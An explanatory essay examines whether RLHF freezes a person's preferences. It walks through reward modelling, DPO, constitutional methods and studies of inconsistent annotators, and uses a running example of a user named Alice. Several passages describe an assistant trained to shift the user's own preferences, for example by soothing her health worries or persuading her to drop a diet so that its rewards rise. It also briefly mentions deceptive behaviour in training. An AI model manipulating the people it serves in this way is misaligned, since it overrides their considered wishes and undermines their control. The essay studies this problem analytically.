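# Does Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Fix the Human's Reward Function at Training Time?

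## How human judgements become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements of the systems' output. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which response they would choose, and training then pushes the system towards responses that the second model scores highly. The judgements come from particular people at particular moments. If those people later change their minds, the learned scores stay the same unless someone collects new judgements.

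*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a user named Alice. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. The assistant must then either refuse her current request or break the promise she had asked it to keep.

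The second part of the example adds training. Suppose the assistant learned its behaviour by maximising Alice's future satisfaction, and that during training, soothing her worries about health satisfied her more than continually encouraging good habits. The assistant then routinely goes along with her unhealthy eating, her guilt fades, and she ends up sincerely content. The Alice who made the first request might find this outcome horrifying. Here the system has partly caused her change of mind, because training can reward influence over the person who gives the ratings.

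Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods do not choose openly between the two Alices, because they model a person's preferences with a single, unchanging reward function. Assessing that claim requires knowing what a reward function is and how RLHF obtains one.

### Reward, policy and horizon

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to an action in a situation. The policy is the system under training, treated as a rule for picking an action in each situation. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines it as the probability of each action in each state. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next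 response.

The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward the policy learns to maximise. With horizon H, training looks for the policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

R(step 0) + R(step 1) + … + R(step H − 1)

With a horizon of one step, the value of an order of fries is the rating it receives. With a horizon of a year of daily exchanges, the sum also includes every later rating, so a reply that lowers today's rating can still raise the total if it improves ratings in the following months. Every term in the sum uses the same R, which has no time index.

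In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for a good answer to a medical question or a helpful reminder about diet. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed splitting such tasks into two parts. One part learns a reward function from the user's feedback, and the other trains a policy by reinforcement learning to maximise that function. The first captures what to achieve and the second how to achieve it. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a two-phase process, but the phases need not follow one another in time. In the set-up of Leike and colleagues they run concurrently, with the user still giving feedback while the policy learns.

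### The pipeline, step by step

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the scheme to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. A monograph by Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, still outlines the standard process as supervised fine-tuning, generating preference data, reward modelling and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning.

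**Supervised fine-tuning.** Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, whom they hired to write good responses to prompts. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next piece of text on the internet. Further training on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts, taught it to write responses like the contractors'.

The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this set produced far more comparisons than rankings. Customers had typed most of the prompts into a public test page, so the contractors had to infer what the customer wanted. They were told to skip a prompt if its purpose was very unclear.

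**Fitting the reward model.** The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it returns a single number for a prompt and a response. Its numbers acquire a meaning through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats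 the other.

Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the person chose A and about 1.31 if the person chose B, so a choice the model gave a low probability moves the scores more. The fitted model imitates people's choices imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted about 72% of choices correctly for contractors in the training groups and about 70% for those in the group left out.

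**Optimising the policy.** In the last stage, the language model writes a response to a prompt and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts in this stage and no human labels, because the reward model's scores replaced the contractors' judgements.

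A policy that chases the score without limit tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

score − β × log(probability of the response under the new policy / its probability under the starting model)

The average of the logarithm over responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how strongly drift is penalised. Chen and colleagues give the exact optimum, which multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely at the start, with scores 2 and 1. At β = 1, the tuned policy gives the better-scoring response 73% of the time, the same rate at which people are predicted to prefer it. This rises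 to 88% at β = 0.5 and above 99.99% at β = 0.1. With a weak penalty, the policy therefore almost always gives a response that only a moderate majority of judgements are predicted to favour.

The method worked well enough to become standard. Contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues specify that they aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

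### What the reward model takes in and what it leaves out

Annotators' judgements vary, but the reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the response, with nothing to indicate who made a comparison, on what day, or in what frame of mind. A fitted probability of 73% may reflect 73 people in 100 who always prefer response A, or one person who prefers it on 73 occasions in 100, and the scores are the same in both cases.

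Suppose Alice rates her own assistant. In January she compares a refusal with a completed fast-food order and chooses the refusal every time. In March she sees the same pair after the same prompt and chooses the order every time. If the data contain equal numbers of each judgement, the best fit is a score difference of zero, which predicts that Alice is indifferent, even though she had a clear preference in both months.

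A change of mind can also reach the reward model through what people write. If the conversation contains both of Alice's instructions, a contractor can read them and decide whether the assistant should refuse. The reward model can learn from such cases that the latest instruction overrides earlier ones, or that an earlier commitment binds. Either rule reflects the contractor's view of how to treat people who change their minds, which the reward model then applies to every user in Alice's position. A contractor's own change of mind can't reach the reward model this way, because neither the prompt nor the response records it.

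Christiano and colleagues made one allowance for inconsistent answers. They assumed a 10% chance that the person responds at random, reasoning that human raters make errors at some constant rate. This treats inconsistency as noise around a stable preference, so the model could not distinguish a preference that changed halfway through data collection from a run of mistakes.

The score also covers only a short span. In the InstructGPT set-up, an episode ends after one response, and Chi and colleagues note that the usual formulation for language models amounts to a decision problem with a horizon of one step. The response's later effects on the reader influence the score only to the extent that the annotator foresaw them and considered them when ranking.

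### Labels collected once and labels collected repeatedly

The pipeline described so far does not specify when people give their judgements. A developer can collect all the comparisons first and then train the policy against the finished reward model, or keep collecting them as the policy changes.

Christiano and colleagues collected human judgements throughout training. They trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games, and showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. People compared clips of the policy's recent behaviour while the policy acted and learned from the current reward estimate, and while that estimate was refitted to all the comparisons collected so far. Contractors took three to five seconds for an average comparison, and the experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

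To test whether the repetition mattered, the same team ran a version in which all the labels came from the beginning of training, and it did poorly. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. Christiano and colleagues explain that the policy moves into situations the early clips never covered, where the reward model has captured only part of the true objective. Leike and colleagues report the same problem in later Atari work, where an agent trained against a frozen reward model had a predicted score that kept rising while its actual game score fell sharply.

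These results strongly support collecting new labels during training, but the need comes from changes in the policy, not in the person. In the Pong comparison, a program supplied the labels by always choosing the clip that earned more points. Its rule never changed, yet labels collected only at the start of training still failed. Repeated collection covers behaviour the evaluator had not yet seen. It can also register a change in the evaluator's preferences, but only weakly in this design, because each refit pools old comparisons with new ones and the rate of questions falls by about half each time the number of training steps doubles.

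InstructGPT falls between the two schedules. Ouyang and colleagues write that comparison and optimisation can alternate indefinitely, with new comparisons of the best current policy's outputs used to train a new reward model. However, most of their comparisons were of outputs from the supervised models that preceded reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues distinguish offline from online RLHF. Offline RLHF uses a preference dataset collected in advance. Online RLHF repeatedly draws new pairs of answers from the current policy, collects a preference between them, adds the result to a growing dataset and trains again. Both versions are modelled with a single "ground truth reward function", which depends on the prompt and the response and generates every comparison in every round. Their guarantees for an online algorithm measure its shortfall against that function over all rounds. More rounds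 bring the estimate closer to the function, assuming the function doesn't change.

### Variants of the pipeline

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It takes the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty and rearranges it to express the score in terms of the policy. The score of a response equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the tuned policy and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so the extra term cancels and the developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons. The data are still pairs of responses, each with a recorded winner and no record of the judge's state.

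As a result, people use the term "RLHF" loosely. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) observes that people now use it for several overlapping approaches. He places RLHF within a broader family, preference fine-tuning, which also includes DPO and its descendants.

In another variant, a model replaces the human judge. Chen and colleagues allow the source of a preference to be either a human labeller or a scoring model, and their equations are the same for both. With AI-written feedback, developers can obtain as many comparisons as they want without asking a person each time. Human judgement then enters earlier, through the data and instructions that shaped the scoring model, and a person who later changes their mind is separated from the policy by one more model. Chen and colleagues also list reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards among current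 techniques. Its reward comes from checking the answer, for example whether a mathematical result is correct, so this part of training doesn't use anyone's preferences between responses.

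## What it means to fix a person's reward function

A person's reward function can be fixed only if the person has one. Carroll and colleagues define a person's current reward function as the estimate that the best available reward-learning technique would produce if applied to the person in their present cognitive state. This estimate covers how the person would now evaluate any action in any situation. A cognitive state is everything in a person that affects their evaluations at that moment, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.

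If the same technique gives different results for the same person at different times, that person's reward function has changed. Carroll and colleagues imagine two runs 80 years apart. For Alice, the two months between January and March would be enough to produce different results.

The definition covers far more than considered preferences. Existing techniques generally assume that people have full information and choose roughly in line with what they want, so they would infer that people who click on clickbait want it and that a beginner who plays chess badly is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to count a new belief about the world as a change of reward function, and debatable whether becoming full counts as one, but they include in the reward whatever the learning technique can't separate from preference. A reward model that stays the same may therefore preserve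 a passing mood or a false belief along with a preference.

### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that RLHF fixes the human's reward function could mean any of four things:

1. The omission claim: the reward model has no variable for the evaluator's cognitive state.
2. The freezing claim: the reward model's parameters stay the same while the policy trains against it.
3. The snapshot claim: the scores refer to the person as they were at one moment.
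4. The persistence claim: the deployed system keeps serving those preferences after the person has changed.

The omission claim follows from the standard pipeline, in which the reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the response. It holds no matter how often developers collect labels.

The freezing claim is true when a developer finishes collecting comparisons, fits the reward model and only then optimises the policy. It doesn't hold for the Atari and robot experiments by Christiano and colleagues, who kept refitting the reward model throughout training, so its parameters were fixed only between refits. The claim also doesn't cover deployment. In the standard set-up, no reward model computes scores while Alice talks to her assistant. The policy's parameters are constant then, so old preferences can persist only through behaviour the policy has already learned.

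The snapshot claim doesn't follow from either of these. A dataset without dates may still contain labels from many dates, and a reward model fitted to it combines judgements from the whole collection period. The pooled fit to Alice's January and March labels matched her preference in neither month. RLHF for language models also usually combines labels from many people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that this pooling amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in every voter's ranking. The same arithmetic applies when the voters are one person at different times. The snapshot claim is true only if the labels come from people whose relevant judgements did not change during collection.

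### From a missing variable to a system that serves the past

The persistence claim is the one with practical consequences, and it needs the most help. Suppose that Alice labels all the data for her own assistant. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The scores depend only on the prompt and the response.
2. Every comparison came from Alice in January, when she preferred refusals.
3. Nobody revises the scores or the policy after January.
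4. Training succeeds, so the policy gives high-scoring responses, including in later conversations.
5. In the March conversation, the January scores still rank a refusal above a completed order.

Therefore the assistant refuses Alice's order in March.

The pipeline guarantees Premise 1, the omission claim. Premise 2 is a stipulation that suits a personal assistant with a single round of labelling, but it doesn't fit InstructGPT, whose labels came from contractors rather than its users. If Alice used a system like InstructGPT, her change of mind could not make its labels out of date in the intended sense, because they never described her. The system would apply the contractors' idea of good service to her both before and after she changed her mind.

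Premise 3 concerns what developers do after training. They can collect new labels and train again, but the system may already have influenced the person who supplies the labels. Premise 4 is empirical, since the Atari experiments showed that reward models become unreliable in situations the labels never covered. A conversation in which Alice takes back her instruction could easily be such a situation, and the assistant's reply would then depend on how the reward model extrapolates.

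The argument depends on premise 5, its last premise. Alice's March conversation differs from the January one because it contains a new instruction to disregard the old one, so premise 5 depends on what the January scores imply for a prompt like that. Her original instruction covered future requests, so if someone had shown her an imaginary conversation in which she later gave in, she might well have chosen the refusal. Premise 5 would then hold, and the assistant would resist her in March because she had wanted it to. But she might instead have labelled hundreds of ordinary exchanges and consistently preferred responses that did what the latest message asked. In that case the scores would be higher for following the March instruction, and premise 5 would be false.

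### A fixed rule that follows changing wishes

The second possibility underlies the strongest objection to the persistence claim, that a constant rule need not produce constant behaviour. A waiter who always brings what the customer orders follows one rule but brings different dishes. A frozen reward model can work the same way if it gives high scores to responses that do what the user currently asks.

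Suppose that the reward model has learned these scores for two versions of Alice's conversation:

| Conversation so far | Score for refusing | Score for ordering |
|---|---|---|
| January instruction, then a plain request for fast food | 2 | 1 |
| January instruction, then an explicit retraction and the same request | 1 | 3 |

The four numbers never change. If both responses start out equally likely and the penalty weight β is 0.5, the trained policy refuses 88% of the time in the first conversation and places the order 98% of the time in the second. The assistant follows Alice's change of mind even though the parameters are frozen.

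Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that RLHF annotators rarely report what they personally want. They answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind", meaning whether something is good as an example of its type. An annotator can rank a recipe for liver and onions highly without wanting to eat it. Because the prompts contain thousands of different wishes, the common element in the labels is a standard for how well a response serves the user's wish. That standard can extend to wishes nobody had during labelling.

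A theorem in the appendix to the paper by Carroll and colleagues further supports the objection. It shows that any rule for scoring a whole history of interaction can be written as a single, unchanging reward function, whether the rule uses Alice's January preferences, her current ones or some average. The construction adds the complete history so far, including the person's cognitive state at each step, to the description of the situation. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals the total that the rule assigns to the history. A policy is optimal under this fixed reward exactly when it is optimal under the original rule. Fixing the reward function therefore doesn't rule out any way of treating a change of mind.

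However, the theorem assumes that someone has already chosen the rule, and Carroll and colleagues stress that the construction doesn't help with choosing one. The scores in the table reflect one such choice, that an explicit retraction outranks an earlier commitment. Alice would agree with it in March but might have rejected it in January, and a contractor who had never met her might take either side. Whoever supplied the labels judged when deference was right while in some cognitive state of their own. The reward model therefore fixes how much authority Alice's latest instruction carries, though not what she wants to eat. If she later spends a week in hospital and wishes her assistant had held firm, the score for going along with a retraction stays at 3.

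The theorem also relies on a history that records cognitive states, whereas an RLHF reward model receives only text. Suppose that by June Alice's doctor has told her the diet is unnecessary. She no longer wants refusals but hasn't mentioned it, and she types the same request that the assistant refused in January. Because the prompt is the same, the reward model gives each response the same score, and the policy is as likely to refuse as it was in January.

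A human assistant can't read Alice's mind either, but might notice that she looks well and ask about it. If annotators prefer responses that ask whether the doctor's advice has changed, training makes the model ask such questions more often, and Alice's answer puts the hidden change into the text. This works only if an annotator foresaw the need to ask and Alice knows that she has changed. In the version of her story where the assistant soothes her worries, her guilt fades gradually, so she may not notice any change to report.

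Deference raises a different problem once training covers more than one response. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a reward R(s, c), where s is the situation and c is the context, such as the user's current instruction. The system does what the instruction requires within each context, but its training objective adds up rewards across contexts. It therefore has an incentive to enter contexts where higher rewards are available, for example by persuading the user to give instructions that are easier to satisfy. In the table, the best available score is 2 under Alice's original instruction and 3 after she retracts it. Over ten exchanges, an assistant that refuses every time scores 20. One that spends the first exchange talking her out of her diet, scoring 0, can reach 27 by deferring to her new instruction in the other nine. This incentive doesn't arise in the same form in the InstructGPT set-up,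 where every episode ends after one response.

The objection succeeds against the claim that RLHF generally leads to persistence, because a model trained on fixed scores can still serve a person's changed preferences. The reply establishes the narrower claim that training fixes a rule for handling changes of mind. This rule reflects the labellers' judgement and can respond only to changes that appear in the text.

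### Direct preference optimisation and written principles

The omission claim holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), because the score it implies for a response still depends only on the prompt and the response. The freezing claim doesn't literally apply, because the policy's probabilities define that score, which therefore changes with every training step. The set of comparisons stays constant during training, and the policy and its implied score freeze when training ends.

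Using DPO doesn't affect the other two claims. If Alice made every comparison in January, the data reflect her preferences in January. DPO can also train a model to defer to the latest instruction as well as any other method can, if her comparisons favour that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explicitly include DPO in their criticism of reward learning because it also represents preferences as a reward to optimise.

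Some developers replace many of the human comparisons with feedback based on a written document. In constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and developers then use the revisions for further training. A rubric is a more specific list of criteria that a scoring model uses to grade responses. Neither method normally takes as input the cognitive state of the user or of the people who wrote the document, so the omission claim holds here too. The document also stays the same until someone edits it. An edit can change every later grade without new human comparisons, so these methods are easier to update than a large set of labels, provided that someone notices the need.

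The snapshot claim is closer to literally true here, because a document has a date and its drafters held particular views when they finished it. But the grades also depend on how the model applies words such as "harmful", using patterns it learned from text that many people wrote over many years.

Written principles differ from comparisons most on persistence. A constitution can address Alice's case explicitly, for instance with a clause that the latest instruction prevails unless the user earlier asked the assistant to hold them to a commitment. In a set of comparisons, the same rule would be implicit in thousands of separate choices. People can read and dispute the clause before training begins, but it is still the drafters' answer to the question of deference, and it applies only when the conversation reveals a change.

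### Static and dynamic alignment

A paper on the online forum LessWrong, *static vs dynamic alignment*, draws a related distinction between two goals a trained system might have. A statically aligned system wants the specific things that people wanted when it was trained, while a dynamically aligned system wants whatever people want now. The paper compares this to a request for the plant on the table with the most flowers. The speaker may have one particular plant in mind, or may want whichever plant fits the description. In the second case, if someone adds a plant with twice as many flowers, that becomes the right one to bring. Similarly, if people trained a system to promote welfare and later widened their idea of welfare, only a dynamically aligned system would adopt the wider idea.

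The paper prefers dynamic alignment in most cases but expects training to produce the static kind, for three main reasons:

- **Simplicity.** A static target doesn't move. A dynamic system has to detect shifts in what people want, revise its subordinate goals to match and cope with desires that never came up in training.
- **Speed.** A static system can skip the step of checking whether its current aims still match people's wishes.
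- **Situational awareness.** This is a system's understanding of its surroundings and of its own position as an AI in training. Developers may restrict it to lower the risk of deceptive behaviour. A static system could still function under such limits, according to the paper, but a dynamic one could not.

The paper itself weakens the first two points. It acknowledges that speed and simplicity have little influence, because a competent static system would also track what people want to predict whether they will help or hinder it. It also describes how to train a dynamic system by rewarding it for recognising and fulfilling any desire a person expresses, and by varying those desires widely, using simulated ones if real people's are too alike.

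That recipe is fairly close to instruction-following RLHF. InstructGPT's customers wanted many different things, and training rewarded responses that contractors thought served each request, so a policy that learned to pursue one fixed wish would have scored badly. The awareness argument is also much weaker for chatbots, because a chatbot must understand the conversation to respond to Alice's latest message but does not need to know that it is a model in training. Ordinary training therefore seems to favour dynamic behaviour for the wishes that users express.

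The static prediction is more plausible for the standards behind the labels, such as what counts as harmful or when to refuse. These standards vary much less from prompt to prompt than requests do, and training offers little reward for anticipating how they might change. A system that is dynamic about requests can therefore still be static about standards. The argument is conceptual and isn't backed by training runs. The paper explains that testing it would be difficult because static and dynamic systems behave alike until people's goals change, so a tester would have to simulate a change and get the system to believe it.

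Dynamic alignment wouldn't settle Alice's case either. The paper describes someone who resolves at New Year to exercise for 30 minutes every day but, at 11:30 pm on 12 January, badly wants to go to bed. The person has both desires at that moment, so a system that pursues whatever they currently want still has to choose between the stronger impulse and the longer-term plan.

### Is there one true reward function?

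Carroll and colleagues doubt that Alice has a single, stable reward function beneath her changes that a better technique could uncover. They argue that even if she does, developers have only two ways to find it, and neither is feasible.

One way to fix a person's reward function is to correct their biased and inconsistent feedback, which requires an accurate model of how that feedback departs from what they truly want. The standard model is Boltzmann rationality, which generalises the Bradley-Terry model and makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its value. It treats mistakes as random, but people's mistakes are often systematic. Learning the biases from the data doesn't solve the problem in general, because different combinations of goals and biases explain the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention an extreme case, in which the same choices could come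 from someone who sensibly pursues their goals or from someone with the opposite goals who reliably acts against them. Preferring simpler explanations isn't enough to rule out the second possibility.

The other way is to put people in a state where their feedback needs no correction. Roderick Firth's omniscient ideal observer would be in such a state, and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But nobody can collect labels from people in these conditions. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers will have to work with learned reward functions that change, or at least appear to change.

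This argument is stronger on access than on existence, and partial corrections remain possible. If Alice's March request rested on a mistaken belief that her illness had gone, an assistant could serve her better by considering what she would want with the correct information, which doesn't require omniscience. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution when preferences change through learning, but argue that it fails when values themselves change through drift, deliberate choice or adaptation to circumstances. The contented Alice may not have overlooked any fact, in which case better information gives no reason to prefer one version of her to the other.

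Changing preferences are only one of the difficulties that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise. They object more broadly to what they call the preferentist approach to alignment, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values and that AI systems should aim to satisfy them. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and may have no settled ranking when values conflict. They also question whether a "human reward function" is a coherent idea. Treating preferences as static is reasonable for short interactions on narrow tasks, but not for an assistant that someone uses for years.

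On this view, the usual description of RLHF is mistaken because the labels are data about standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and training aligns the system with those standards rather than with any person's preferences. This view conflicts less than it first appears to with the definition used by Carroll and colleagues (Micah Carroll co-wrote both papers). They define the reward function as whatever a learning technique extracts from someone's evaluations. A contractor's verdict on how well a response follows instructions is also an evaluation, and the contractor's standards can change too.

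Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose training towards the ideal of a good assistant, which admits uncertainty about what the person wants and leaves hard choices to them. It recognises that their values can take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values develop without manipulating or restricting them. Annotators' judgments reflect this ideal more than their private preferences, but the ideal supports both answers in Alice's case. Her health may be the deeper value, which favours refusing the order, while respect for her autonomy favours placing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society has to decide collectively what the ideal requires, but any decision that developers train into a system will again be fixed at a particular time.

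## Whether annotators' judgements stay the same

The snapshot claim holds only if annotators' judgements stay the same during collection. Developers rarely find out whether they do, because in most datasets each annotator judges a given pair of responses at most once. Several research teams have tested this by repeating questions, rewording them or secretly switching an annotator's choice. Annotators' answers vary a good deal, but much of that variation could occur without any change in what they want.

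### Five explanations for a changed answer

Suppose a dataset contains 100 comparisons between a cautious and a direct answer to the same medical question, and the cautious answer won 60 of them. At least five different histories could produce that record:

| Explanation | What happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Annotators prefer the cautious answer but often misread or click the wrong button | Repeated answers scatter, whatever the date or wording |
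| Differences between people | Sixty annotators always prefer caution and forty always prefer directness | Each person gives the same answer again |
| Changed beliefs | Annotators learned partway through that the treatment is safer than they had thought | Answers shift when people receive that information |
| Changed preferences | Annotators came to value frankness more, with no new facts | The shift lasts, even among people with the same information |
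| Preferences formed when the question is asked | Annotators had no view until they saw the pair, and whatever came to mind first decided it | Answers move with the wording, the order or the neighbouring examples |

A reward model fitted to this record gives the cautious answer the same advantage, about 0.41, in all five cases. Changed beliefs and changed preferences both change the reward function in Carroll and colleagues' sense. Random error does not change it. If people differ from one another, there are several reward functions, each of which may be stable. If people form a preference only when asked, there may have been no reward function for that question beforehand.

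The explanations can also combine. A tired annotator may click carelessly, which is random error, and may also lose patience with long answers, which is a temporary change of preference. Even to separate random error from differences between people, researchers need to ask the same person the same question more than once.

### When the question shapes the answer

Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to RLHF in *Position*. They cite Philip Converse's 1964 study, in which people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, correlated only weakly on several issues. They also cite experiments in which people chose differently when a 90% survival rate was described as a 10% mortality rate.

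Annotators can change their answers without changing their reward function. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) designed experiments that hold the reward function fixed. They taught people the points system of a simple delivery game, in which a vehicle loses one point per move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People then compared pairs of short routes.

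The same points can lead to different judgements of a route. One way to judge it is to add up the points earned along it, which researchers call its partial return. Another is to measure how far the driver departed from the best possible play, which they call regret. A vehicle that collects a coin while driving away from its destination does well on partial return but badly on regret.

In the first experiment, one group of 39 people saw each route's partial return, another group of 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Nobody told the first two groups to use the number, but each group's choices still moved towards the measure it saw (p < 0.01). In groups of ten, teaching people to calculate one of the measures also moved their choices towards it.

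Changing only the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, when people were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which they preferred, their answers moved significantly towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved answers slightly towards regret, but this change was not statistically significant.

These people all knew the same points system, so the screen and the wording changed how they used it to choose. The result also casts doubt on whether stable answers reflect stable preferences, since a developer who never changes the interface may mistake its effect for the annotators' preference. However, chatbot annotators have no points table to consult, and the groups in the wording experiment were very small.

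Annotators' standards can also change as they read. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners build automatic checks for a language model's output. The model had to pick out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes to choose criteria, grade outputs as good or bad and compare the checks with their grades.

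Shankar and colleagues found that participants' criteria changed while they graded outputs, which they call criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Some participants added criteria when they met a kind of bad output they hadn't expected. Others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades.

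Another participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, because they wanted to match their earlier grades. Someone checking only for consistency would have taken this as evidence of a stable preference, even though the participant had changed their mind and hidden it.

In criteria drift, people seem to be working out for the first time what they want from a new task, although their preferences could also be changing. The participants were also developers setting their own standards, whereas RLHF contractors usually follow written instructions. But those instructions leave words such as "helpful" open to interpretation, so contractors' criteria may also drift, though less.

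### Choices that annotators did not recognise

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a method called choice blindness to test how firm people's preferences between two responses are. People are told that they chose the response they rejected, and those with a firm preference might be expected to object. In the original choice blindness experiments, psychologists asked people to choose between two faces, secretly switched the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time.

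Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to choose between two chatbot responses in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic collected for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. After some choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page and asked them to justify choosing it. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that described it as their choice.

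Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 switches (95% confidence interval: 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their switches. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. They then praised the rejected response as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

The written justifications show that fewer people took over the switched choice than the headline figure suggests:

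| What the justification reflected | Share of switched trials |
|---|---|
| The participant noticed the switch | 9% |
| Content of the response they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Content of the response they had rejected | 21% |
| General praise that fits either response | 35.5% |

In about a third of the trials, people raised no objection but described the response they had originally chosen. They clearly defended the response they had rejected in only about a fifth. The switch was also hard to notice because the page showed a single response with no label and no comparison. Participants may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, or trusted the page over their memory.

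The experiment is strong evidence that people have poor access to their own recent choices, but weaker evidence about labels, because an ordinary annotation system records the original click and nobody switches it. Wu did not test whether the clicks themselves are stable by showing people the same pairs again later, and lists this as future work. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That could reflect careless clicks, weak preferences or real differences between the two groups of annotators.

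Using language models as judges doesn't guarantee stability either. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had in fact rejected. Nine accepted the false report in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52% when its first answer gave a choice without reasoning. These models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to those.

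### Inconsistent raters and judgements of harm

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same instability in two public datasets with ratings on a scale of about 100 points. In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies in their own conversations, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. The team searched for near-identical items that the same person had rated and counted ratings that differed by at least 15 points as inconsistent.

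By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are included, and is 55% in an appendix that uses about 44,000 pairs. People weigh many considerations when they rate a whole conversation and may reasonably score similar exchanges differently, so neither figure estimates error alone.

Exact repeats are more informative. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, where the person had no real preference to report, and another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In one case, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about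 whether Kanye West is a good role model. This case belongs to the second group because the reply can seem either balanced or evasive.

The team selected these 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions do not describe RLHF labels in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which content people can have a preference about. An annotator who held a view about neutrality and changed it between two sessions would look the same as one who constructed a preference in each session.

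Wording also affected ratings in PluriHarms. The team identified three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 17% of 281 cases, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave the maximum harm score to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues gave each annotator an inconsistency ratio, which compares how much the annotator's ratings vary within a topic with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing annotators with high ratios reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

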